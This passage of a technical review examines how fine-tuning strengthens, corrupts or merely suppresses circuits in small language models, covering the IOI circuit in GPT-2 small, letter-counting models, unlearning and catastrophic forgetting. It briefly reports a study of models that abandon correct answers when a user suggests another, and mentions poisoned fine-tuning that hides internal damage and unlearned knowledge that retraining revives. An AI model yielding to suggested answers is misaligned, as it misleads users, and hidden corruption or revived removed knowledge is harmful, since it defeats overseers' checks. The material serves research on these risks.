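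Part of this gap probably comes from the counting method. A component has many connections and leaves the circuit only when it has lost all of them, so connections will tend to change faster than components. But the changed connections do seem to show where learning happens. When the researchers gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers with the most changed connections, accuracy on the same problems reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. The heads in a circuit can therefore stay the same while the way they work together changes substantially.

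A circuit's size is not a reliable sign of its condition either. Chhabra and colleagues' circuit grew by 40% over 100 epochs, whereas *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved the size of circuits. But their methods differ. *Circuit Condensation* looks for a small set of connections that preserves performance, while Chhabra and colleagues manually trace the heads that affect the answer. Fine-tuning could concentrate most of the computation in fewer connections while also creating weak duplicates elsewhere.

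Strengthening a circuit can also make a model's answers worse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, eight attention heads accounted for most of these switches. Resetting those heads' outputs to what they were without the remark reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while doing the same to random heads reversed at most 8%. Most of the models already followed such hints before they were trained as assistants, and the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons.

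This change did not come from the heads' query and output weights. When Gupta and colleagues copied those weights from the pretrained model into the finished assistant, its tendency to give in barely changed. Swapping attention patterns in six earlier layers between the models before and after reinforcement learning moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to suggested answers. A head's behaviour can thus change a great deal because of what happens in earlier layers, which also matters for interpreting damage to the IOI circuit.

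### Training on random names

Chhabra and colleagues' Name Moving dataset replaces the final name in each sentence with a random one, so that "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" becomes "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". Nothing earlier in the sentence predicts the new name, so a model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all the names in the dataset.

After three epochs, GPT-2 small had come close to this. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the five highest logits were:

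| Next word | Logit |
|---|---|
| Mary | 21.70 |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 |
| Melissa | 21.34 |
| Christine | 21.24 |
| Stephanie | 21.08 |

"Mary" still comes first, so a test that records only the top answer would show no loss. "Mary" also beats "John", the usual comparison, by at least 0.62, since "John" is not among the top five. But "Mary" is only about 1.35 times as likely as "Elizabeth", a name that does not appear in the prompt. This small preference disappeared with more training.

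The circuit was more damaged than the answer suggests. Chhabra and colleagues found that the name movers could no longer copy the right name at all. They traced the problem to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. After training, these heads steered them away from both names. The backup and negative name movers deteriorated as well. The researchers found no new mechanism that suppressed the right answer.

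"Mary" still ranks first among the model's predictions, but the reason is unclear if the name movers no longer copy it. Chhabra and colleagues interpret its small lead as a remnant of the old ability, but they illustrate it with a single prompt. "Mary" is a common name and might rank first whatever the sentence says. Replacing "Mary" with "Elizabeth" in the sentence would help settle this, because "Elizabeth" should then rank first if some of the ability remains.

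The description fits name movers that have lost their input but might still copy any name they attended to. Patching the original model's S-inhibition output into the damaged model would test this. Chhabra and colleagues report cross-model patches only from the fine-tuned models into the original, so their results don't settle the question.

### Training on the repeated name

In the Subject Duplication dataset, the repeated name is the answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", so training on it teaches the opposite of the original task. Within five epochs, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, which makes the wrong name more than 60,000 times as likely as the right one.

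The name movers changed the most. Head 9.9 now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered the logit of the correct name. The negative name movers now suppressed the repeated name, which made them slightly helpful for the original task. The S-inhibition heads still influenced where both kinds of name mover attended, but so weakly that ablating them made no significant difference.

The failure of the S-inhibition heads can explain only part of the collapse. In the original circuit, knocking out these heads produces only a near tie between the two names. For the logit difference to fall to −11.06, either the name movers' own altered weights or a signal from other heads must direct them to the repeated name. The name movers, or heads that have joined them, must also write more strongly, because even inverting the S-inhibition signals in the original model lowered the logit difference only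 to −3.16. The final score is close in magnitude to the 11.56 that three epochs of correct data produced. Both kinds of training seem to have strengthened the copying of names, with the corrupted data favoring the repeated name.

Chhabra and colleagues find the switch in the negative name movers surprising, and they suggest that these heads and the name movers are somehow intertwined. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' account of copy suppression could explain the switch. If a negative name mover suppresses whichever name earlier layers predict, it will suppress "Mary" when the name movers write "Mary" and "John" when they write "John". The head may therefore be doing exactly what it did before, even though its effect on the task has reversed. Transplanting its fine-tuned weights into the original model would test this. If the head went back to suppressing "Mary", that would mean fine-tuning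 had mainly changed its input.

Prakash and colleagues argued that, since fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms, careful development of the base model could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. The GPT-2 small result also weakens this argument, because five epochs of training on corrupted data were enough to make mostly existing heads produce the wrong answer with great confidence.

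### A corruption with no noticeable effect

The Duplication dataset changes the second mention of the repeated name instead of the answer, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". Chhabra and colleagues designed it to disrupt the duplicate token and induction heads, which detect that a name has occurred before. They found no significant change in the circuit at any training length they tried and left the explanation for future work.

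A likely reason is that this data never penalises what the circuit does. No name occurs twice before the answer, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect, and there is little reason for training to change them. The answer is still a name from the sentence, so copying one remains useful. In these experiments, only datasets with wrong answers damaged the circuit, and those datasets reward the opposite result when a name is repeated.

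### Where patching located the damage

Chhabra and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time from the corrupted models into the original to check whether the damage lay in the circuit or elsewhere. For both harmful datasets, most of the heads with the largest effects belonged to the original circuit. A few heads outside it also had an effect, including head 8.11 after Subject Duplication training. They conclude that the corruption is localised, meaning that training altered the circuit's own parts and did not build a separate mechanism to override them.

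The evidence is good for changes to single attention heads but weaker for changes that matter only in combination. If ten heads outside the circuit each changed slightly, replacing them one at a time could miss their joint effect.

Chhabra and colleagues found that no MLP layer except the first contributed much to the strengthening, the corruption or the recovery. But they looked at the layers individually, and in the original model the MLP layers matter a great deal together. A small change spread across several layers could have contributed to the failure.

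### A second task, with damage in a different place

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task whose circuit other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 17. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones.

After three epochs of training on correct data, the full model reached 95% and the circuit alone reached 84%, about the level of the full original model. Head 9.1, which attends to the starting year, wrote that year about twice as strongly as before (36.72 on average, up from 17.31). The layer 9 MLP, which helps favour later years, also had a stronger effect but followed the same pattern.

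The researchers trained GPT-2 on corrupted sentences in which the war ends before it starts. After three epochs, its score had fallen to −97%. Most of the attention heads, including 9.1, dropped out of the circuit. The few that remained, such as 8.1, still attended to the starting year and produced much the same output as before. The MLP layers, which had favoured later years, now favoured earlier ones.

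The important damage in this task was thus in the MLP layers, whereas in the IOI task it was in the attention heads. Someone who tested only attention patterns would have found head 8.1 working normally and could have missed the cause of the failure. The loss of head 9.1 is ambiguous because the researchers found this circuit with an automatic search for components that matter to the model's output. A head can disappear from such a circuit because its weights have changed or because the rest of the model no longer uses its output.

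The experiments test one small model on two tasks, both of which use short, repetitive sentences with a clear right answer. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks need further work, and they see the slowness of mapping circuits as the main obstacle. Their corrupted data also targets one skill directly. When ordinary fine-tuning damages a skill, it usually does so as a side effect of teaching something else. The results show that a circuit can fail in these ways, but not how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

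### How much of the circuit stayed intact

Structure, function and strength came apart in these experiments. The table applies the three senses of "intact" to each corrupted dataset.

| Training data | Answer | Structure | Function | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | Right name narrowly first, then lost | Changes mostly within the original heads | Name movers stop copying, and S-inhibition heads steer away from both names | Almost gone |
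| Repeated name | Wrong | Name movers still central, S-inhibition heads no longer matter, a few heads added | Name movers favour the wrong name | Large, in the wrong direction |
| New name at the second mention | No noticeable change | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Wars that end before they start | Wrong | MLP layers still central, most attention heads drop out | MLP layers favour earlier years, remaining heads work as before | Large, in the wrong direction |

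The mechanism's location survived best of the three, but it is the least informative about whether a capability remains. After training on the repeated name, a search for the most important attention heads would again lead to the name movers, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model could still do the task.

Head 9.9 no longer supplies the right name, but it may still copy whichever name it attends to and now attend to the wrong one. Whether it has lost its function depends on which of these tasks counts as its function. Supplying the right name matters more to someone using the model, but whether the head still copies is a better guide to how much a model would have to relearn.

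The random-name model also shows that a model's output can look less damaged than its mechanism. Chhabra and colleagues warn that an attacker might therefore be able to use fine-tuning to alter a model's internal workings while its answers still appear correct. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate such an attack, because anyone who looked beyond the top answer would see the damage in the nearly equal logits.

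### Did retraining revive the circuit or rebuild it?

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the damaged models on correct IOI sentences. The random-name model received three epochs of corrupted data followed by three of correct data, and the repeated-name model received five of each. Both could do the task again. Head 9.9 again copied the right name, more strongly than in the original model, and their circuits closely resembled the original, with a few added heads. The model trained on impossible wars also recovered, scoring 94% after three epochs of correct data, and head 9.1 was back in its circuit.

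The researchers call this neuroplasticity and suggest retraining on clean data as a defence against poisoned data. The circuits found after retraining account for most of the models' performance, with faithfulness scores of 95% and 96% for the two IOI models. These scores don't show where the circuits came from, because a circuit that training had built from scratch could score just as well.

The return of the same heads is better evidence that part of the circuit had survived. GPT-2 small's design does not assign name copying to head 9.9. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so a model that learned the task from a random start would be no more likely to use head 9.9 than any other head in that layer. Training models of this design from different random starts can produce different arrangements of heads, as He and colleagues found, whereas retraining the damaged models restored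 the original arrangement.

The parts of the circuit that survived may not have formed a working mechanism. A few thousand small updates probably leave most of a model's weights close to their original values, so restoring performance would take the least change in the same heads, even if none of them still worked. Some of what those heads did may also have remained useful. The model trained to output the repeated name could still copy names from the sentence very well, and mainly had to learn to copy the other one. It would be misleading to say either that this circuit had been there all along or that retraining built it from scratch.

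The speed of recovery could help separate these possibilities, but only in comparison with a model that never had the skill, and Chhabra and colleagues report no such control. Three epochs of correct data amount to about 1,900 updates on the task, and the same training took the undamaged model from 3.55 to 11.56. It might also teach the task to a model with no trace of the circuit. One way to test this would be to give the circuit's heads random weights and retrain that model in the same way. If the corrupted models recovered much faster, their heads must have kept something useful. If they didn't, the return of the circuit would be better evidence of how easily GPT-2 small learns this task than of what the corrupted training left behind.

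## What do small models with known inner workings show?

Smaller models make it easier to tell whether retraining restores an old mechanism or builds a new one. Researchers can write a mechanism into a network's weights, or use a network small enough to read the weights directly, so they know which mechanism was there before fine-tuning. Training a comparison model that never had the skill also takes little compute.

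### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used such models to study whether fine-tuning removes old capabilities or only changes how the model uses them. They define a capability by a model's internal activations instead of its final answers. Each input x consists of an instruction, such as "count the letter a", and the data to apply it to, x_d. A model M is capable of computing a function f if there is some layer l at which

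Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

for every input in a given range that has this instruction. Read_l is a linear layer that the researchers train to read the answer from the activations at layer l. By this definition, a model can have a capability and still answer every question wrongly.

Fine-tuning may leave the original capability in place and add a small transformation of its output, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Suppose a model that can count the letter a is fine-tuned to count b, using strings that always contain one more b than a. The model can get every training answer right by counting a as before and adding one. The researchers call the original capability weakly relevant to the new task if it helps only through a shortcut like this, and strongly relevant if it solves the new task in general.

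The researchers tested two kinds of model. They built the first with Tracr, a software library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that it counted the letter "a" in a known way. The second was a transformer with about 3 million parameters, which they trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Counting letters was one of its five tasks.

For one version of the trained model, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about a and the rest were about b. The model then counted a correctly 100% of the time and b 27% of the time. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on strings with one more b than a. At a medium learning rate, it learned to count b correctly in 100% of new strings that followed this pattern but 0% of strings that did not, so it had learned only the shortcut. Its accuracy at counting a in strings without the pattern fell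 to 17.5%.

To find the wrapper, the researchers used the product of each weight and its gradient to estimate which neurons' removal would most improve performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, setting 5 to 15 neurons to zero restored the ability to count a's, and performance on the new task fell accordingly. In the compiled network, removing one weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut.

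This is strong evidence that the old mechanism had survived. The researchers used examples of the old task to choose which neurons to switch off, so the pruning was a very small amount of training on that task. But switching off a dozen neurons is very unlikely to create a letter-counting mechanism where none existed.

In another experiment, fine-tuning made a capability fail for one instruction but not for others. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three instruction tokens that all meant "count", then fine-tuned it to count b using only one of them. The model could no longer count a with that token, but if questions about b had been common enough in pretraining, it still counted a perfectly with either of the other two.

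### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Jain and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream after each of the counting model's six layers. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes could read the number of a's about as well as in the original. They did worse only when the researchers used the higher of two learning rates and the old capability was weakly relevant.

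High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the final layer of image models that count objects, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the activations that represent the objects, but patching those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

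A probe can also learn to do some of the task itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a standard check for this, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The check compares the probe's accuracy on the original task with its accuracy on a control task, such as predicting arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well on both, its success is weak evidence about the model.

Counting probes are particularly prone to succeeding on a model that never learned to count. Each *a* in a string shifts the average of the token vectors by a similar amount, so an attention head that only averages over the string could make the count readable. Jain and colleagues compared probe accuracy on the fine-tuned models with accuracy on the original model, which shows how high accuracy could be, but not with accuracy on a model that had never learned to count *a*. Accuracy did drop at the higher learning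 rate, so the probes could not read the count equally well from every network.

Their definition of a capability has the same limitation, because it requires only that a linear layer can read the answer. A model could meet this definition without any working connection between that information and its output. The pruning results matter more here than the probe results, because after pruning the model itself gave the right answers again.

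Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it. The model may encode the information in a form that only a more complex classifier can decode.

### Why a relearning test needs a control

In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain a model on the lost task and compare how quickly it recovers with how quickly a model that never had the capability learns it. Jain and colleagues call this retraining reverse fine-tuning. Their counting models recovered the old capability in 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant to the new task, and in about 3,000 steps when it was weakly relevant. A comparison model, pretrained to count b instead, took 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and learned it only at the higher learning rate.

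A return to perfect accuracy after 3,000 steps does not prove that the capability was there all along, because the comparison model, which lacked it, needed only 50% more steps. The recovery within 100 to 1,000 steps is much better evidence.

The researchers also trained models to give the number of b's when asked to count a's. This is closer to deliberately removing the ability to count a's than teaching a new task is. These models relearned to count a's about as quickly as the others.

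They then repeated the test on language models with 91 million parameters, which they had trained to write children's stories from instructions that could include a plot twist. They tried to remove the ability to write twists with three kinds of fine-tuning, all of which left stories with twists out of the data. One also added the instruction "twist" to stories without any, and another replaced the instruction "foreshadowing" with "twist". The control was a retain model, trained on everything except the data to be forgotten. The table shows how many stories contained a twist as the researchers retrained each model to write them. Of the fine-tuned models, it includes only those trained at the higher of two learning rates.

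| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed from the data | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also "twist" added to stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Also "foreshadowing" replaced with "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Retain model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Two of the three methods had not stopped the model from writing twists. The fairest comparison is between the model trained with false "twist" instructions and the retain model, because both started at 12%. The fine-tuned model was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the retain model had caught up by step 3,000, so testing only at that point would not have shown the difference.

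These percentages are rough. An automatic classifier with 92% accuracy was used to identify stories with a twist, and nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each may come from as few as 16 stories. The models' loss, which measures how well they predict the text of real stories with twists, is better evidence. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the retain model never reached.

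Other work confirms that relearning can be misleading without a control. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers retrained without one of their ten categories. These classifiers had no old knowledge of the missing category to recover, yet an existing relearning method raised their accuracy on it from 0% to between 20% and 89%. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned something with generators retrained without it. The unlearned models relearned more than the retrained ones on a dataset of faces, but less on one of handwritten digits.

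The control also has to match the tested model in everything except the capability. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one condition, Zhou taught the model invented facts. In another, the model saw the same names and answers but never the link between them, and in a third it learned wrong answers. After further training on other facts, the model relearned the facts it had once known faster than it learned facts for which it had seen only the names and answers. Learning a wrong answer first gave no advantage, so practice with the question did not explain the difference.

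The benefit was modest, however. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a new one would have. The model had also only partly forgotten the facts, since it still favoured the right answers more than it did in the comparison condition. One training method nearly eliminated this difference, but only by reducing performance to chance in both conditions, so Zhou excluded it.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that networks can behave identically and contain the same information yet relearn at different speeds. Relearning speed is therefore not a direct measure of what a model has kept, even with a good control.

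### When fine-tuning did change the computation

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, though their results include exceptions. They limit this conclusion to fine-tuning at learning rates well below those used in pretraining, often 10 to 1,000 times lower.

In the compiled network that counts a, the main attention head attends to every a in the string, and it still did after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. When the researchers increased the rate tenfold and used data without the shortcut, the head learned to attend to b but still attended to a as well, and retraining at a very low rate revived the old skill. Another tenfold increase distorted the original attention pattern, and the same kind of retraining no longer revived the skill. If the data contained the shortcut, the head kept attending to a even at the highest rate, because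 counting a was still useful.

A second compiled network was more fragile. It finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first layer and selecting the right one in its third. The researchers fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. The table shows the results at two of the learning rates, using data without a shortcut.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on the old task | Accuracy on the new task | Sorting step |
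|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 91.1% | Kept |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 28.5% | Distorted |

At the lower rate, fine-tuning changed only which letter the network reads off. At the higher rate, it damaged the sorting that both tasks depend on. Testing only the old task would have shown nearly complete failure in both cases, with slightly better performance from the network whose sorting was damaged.

The learning rates themselves do not carry over to ordinary language models. Compiled networks have an unusually large share of weights set to zero, which made training unstable, so Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to the weights and use a simpler training algorithm. In the grammar-trained models, the ability to count the letter "a" came back even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate they tried, although probes became less accurate at reading the count.

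### Reading a network's knowledge from its weights

Probes and relearning are indirect ways to find out what a network has kept. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks so simple that they could look at the weights instead. Each network has two layers and learns to evaluate a logical formula such as

(x6 and x15 and x11 and x10) or (x9 and x3 and x0 and x7) or …

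Each variable is either true or false, and the network should answer "yes" if all the variables in at least one pair of brackets are true. The researchers treat each bracketed group, called a clause, as one piece of knowledge. A neuron that detects a clause has clearly positive weights for that clause's variables. Other neurons lower the output and prevent incorrect "yes" answers.

Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the network's error on the target clause. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original's weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The researchers tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the target clause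 but still recognised the others.

They then compared the weights that encode the clauses before and after removal, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them), which is 0 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Finally, they retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs and recorded when each could again detect the target clause at least 80% of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs.

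| Method | Distance (positive / negative neurons) | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004 / 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 1.013 / 0.989 | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

Gradient ascent left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged, even though the network no longer responded to the clause. A small change was enough to stop the network from answering "yes". Cosine distance ignores the size of the weights, so it would not show whether they had all shrunk by the same proportion. It would also miss a change in the second layer.

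The distance of about 1 after distillation is weaker evidence than it looks. The new network starts from random weights, and nothing makes its neurons take on the same roles as those in the old one. Even a network that had learned the target clause perfectly would probably be about as far from the original. The retraining results are better evidence. The distilled network needed 17 epochs on the target clause, while the network treated with gradient ascent needed 7. Because the distilled network had never trained on the clause, it serves as a rough control, and the comparison suggests that gradient ascent left behind something that helps with relearning the clause.

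More surprisingly, the distilled network failed to learn the clause from data that included all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding has little room for another clause. If so, a network may relearn slowly partly because it is hard to add anything to it, and not only because of what it lacks.

### Recovery from unrelated data

Networks treated with gradient ascent or a task vector sometimes recovered the target clause after training only on other clauses. Recovery was more common when the clauses shared variables, with the failure rate dropping from 54% to 17% for gradient ascent and from 17% to zero for the task vector.

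Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. The removal may have been so slight that almost any disturbance could undo it, or training on the other clauses may have pushed the weights back the way they came. To distinguish these, they compared two changes in the weights that connect a neuron to a clause's variables: d_0, the difference between the original network and the network after removal, and d_f, the change during retraining. They split d_f into a part along the same line as d_0 and a part at right angles to it, then calculated

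parallel fraction = length of the part along d_0 / length of d_f

A random change would give an average of about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. The average was close to 1 in every condition for the task vector method and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 for gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift does not explain the recovery well, and that retraining tends to restore the original encoding.

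The result counts against random drift, but it does not establish a reversal. The parallel fraction is a ratio of lengths, so it has no sign. Weights that moved further from their original values along the same line would also score 1.

The high values may also have a simpler explanation. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training is likely to change a neuron's weights for them by similar amounts. If removal lowers four weights by 0.1 each and retraining then changes each by 0.05, the parallel fraction is 1 whether retraining raises or lowers them. A signed version of the measure would show the direction. The return of the clause suggests that the weights moved back towards their original values, at least in the neurons that mattered most.

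### A signal below the threshold

The clause networks show that a small change can suppress a piece of knowledge, but not exactly how. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) traced one way this can happen in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. In their network, an encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder reconstructs all 16 from them. The researchers placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line in this shared space. They then trained the decoder to stop reconstructing B while keeping the encoder fixed.

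Each output's score passes through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose B raises its output's score by 0.5, and training lowers the bias, a constant added to that score, to −0.8. The score is then −0.3 when B is present and −0.8 when it is absent. ReLU turns both into zero, so the output is the same whether or not B is present, even though the scores before ReLU still differ.

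Samanta and colleagues reset only the bias to its value from before suppression. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random input with B than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Across 100 networks, the average rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the networks detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

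They also tried removing the minus sign from the score instead of restoring the bias. This made B's output much larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159, well below chance. In the example above, the score would become 0.3 with B and 0.8 without it, so the output for B would be higher when B was absent. Restoring an output therefore doesn't necessarily restore the capability, and researchers also need to test the intervention on inputs for which the output should be inactive.

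The researchers varied the network to see when restoring the bias would work. The table shows average AUROC for sets of 30 networks.

| Network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Extra trainable layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Smooth function (GELU) instead of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Encoder learned from data, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |

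With an extra layer, suppression could also change the information that reached the decoder, and restoring the bias helped little. With GELU, which has no sharp cut-off, the output for B became very small but still distinguished inputs with B from those without it almost as well as before. Nothing was hidden in that case, and a test that measured only the size of the output would have wrongly reported a loss. Many language models, including GPT-2, use GELU in their MLP layers.

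The recovery in the original design also depended on the researchers' decision to fix the encoder, which guaranteed that the information about B would survive. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The four compressed numbers still held some information about B, though a linear probe alone would normally have suggested that it was gone. The probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, while a more flexible classifier based on decision trees fell from 0.931 to 0.722. Adding a little random noise to the compressed numbers reduced the classifier's score to 0.502, so the remaining information was faint.

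Much of this weakening did not come from the training signal against B. Samanta and colleagues took networks with B already suppressed and trained them only to reconstruct the other 15 features. The strength of B in the encoder's representation fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, but it stayed at 0.2 when the training inputs never contained B.

The reason is that B takes up space that the other features need. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that the average error on the other features is

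L(v) = L(0) + (σ² / n) vᵀHv

Here v is the direction and strength with which B enters the compressed numbers, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features the network reconstructs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to v. The last term is the error that B causes in those outputs. Training reduces this error by shrinking v, except in directions that do not affect those outputs. So further training on other things can gradually remove a capability that fine-tuning had at first only suppressed.

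### How far the results carry to large models

These experiments show that a network can fail completely at a task while most of the mechanism is still there. They cannot show how often this happens in large language models, because the mechanism's survival depended on conditions the researchers chose, such as low learning rates, a new task that could reuse the old mechanism, or an encoder that could not change.

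The formula for B's interference, for example, assumes that B is unrelated to the other features. Knowledge in a language model is rarely so separate. Much of what a model needs to answer dangerous questions about chemistry also helps with harmless ones, so continued training on harmless text could preserve the knowledge instead of degrading it. Samanta and colleagues say their results do not establish that unlearning works the same way in large language models. They also tried a bias change in a small transformer, which raised the probability of the suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. This does not show that the model had recovered anything, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability.

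Recovery from unrelated data may also work differently in language models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery in these models depended mainly on whether the retraining text had a similar sentence structure to the forgotten text. Data that seems unrelated in topic may therefore still aid recovery if its sentence structure is similar.

Chhabra and colleagues found damage in the circuit's own attention heads in GPT-2 small, which at first does not look like a wrapper. Whether it counts as one may partly depend on where the capability is defined to end. If a linear probe could still recover the right name from the damaged model's residual stream, the model would keep the capability by Jain and colleagues' definition, and the altered name movers, which come late in the circuit, would count as the wrapper. If the capability includes writing the name to the output, the model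 has lost part of it.

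## When a language model forgets a skill, is the skill gone or unused?

Neural networks sometimes lose old skills as a side effect of learning something new, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting and have studied since the late 1980s. Despite the name, new learning does not always wipe out old learning.

In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that fine-tuned language models regained some lost skills when the prompt differed from the fine-tuning data, such as by being in another language. They proposed that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any skill that returns this way must have survived fine-tuning.

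### Facts that disappear and return

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the same idea on invented facts. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

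To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retraining began after those 150 steps, and 96% when it began after all the training on new people. The scoring after retraining was also stricter, since the whole answer had to match, while the 10% counts every answer whose first token was right.

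Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a task. This describes the problem more than it explains it. The new task also consisted of answering questions about people, so it is odd that training on it would stop the model from answering questions about other people.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of fictitious people, A and B, with a separate set of possible answers for each group. For example, everyone in A came from one set of cities and everyone in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered even though no fact about A reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.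 When the new answers came from both sets, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

The researchers reproduced this in a much simpler memory, in which each fact i has a key:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the same for every fact, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part could come from the common wording of questions about hometowns. A layer of weights turns each key into a hidden state h_i, from which the memory reads the answer. Training on new facts changes these weights, and this moves the hidden state of every old fact a at approximately the same rate:

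dh_a/dt = −α δ̄

The term δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right side of the equation is the same for every old fact a, so all the old facts move together. If the new answers all come from one set, their error signals point in a similar direction, and the shared movement raises the logits of that set. Answers from the wrong set then score higher than the correct answers for facts about A, although the positions of those facts relative to one another barely change. Even at the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's own set for most of these facts. In the terms used earlier for the IOI circuit, a competing signal outweighs the old facts.

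The recovery depends on normalisation, which makes a large shared component shrink the part that identifies each fact. This does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new facts, but once it has learned them individually, the shared component interferes with them too, so training shrinks it. In a version of the memory without normalisation, the facts about A never recovered.

To test the explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact's logits into the average change across facts and a remainder. When they subtracted the average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Keeping only the average produced a shallower collapse and a recovery.

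### A bias towards the latest task

A model can also lose a general skill because it no longer selects that skill when a prompt calls for it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate recognising a task from carrying it out:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ P(answer | prompt, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

Each θ is a task the model might perform. Fine-tuning could damage the first factor (the skill itself) or the second (the choice of skill).

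The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of language tasks and then tested them on other tasks, including HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 57.9 to 47.4. When the prompt included five worked examples, the score fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about chance level. The examples should have made the task easier. Since the model could evidently still do some of the task without them, the lower score with examples does not measure how much of the skill was left.

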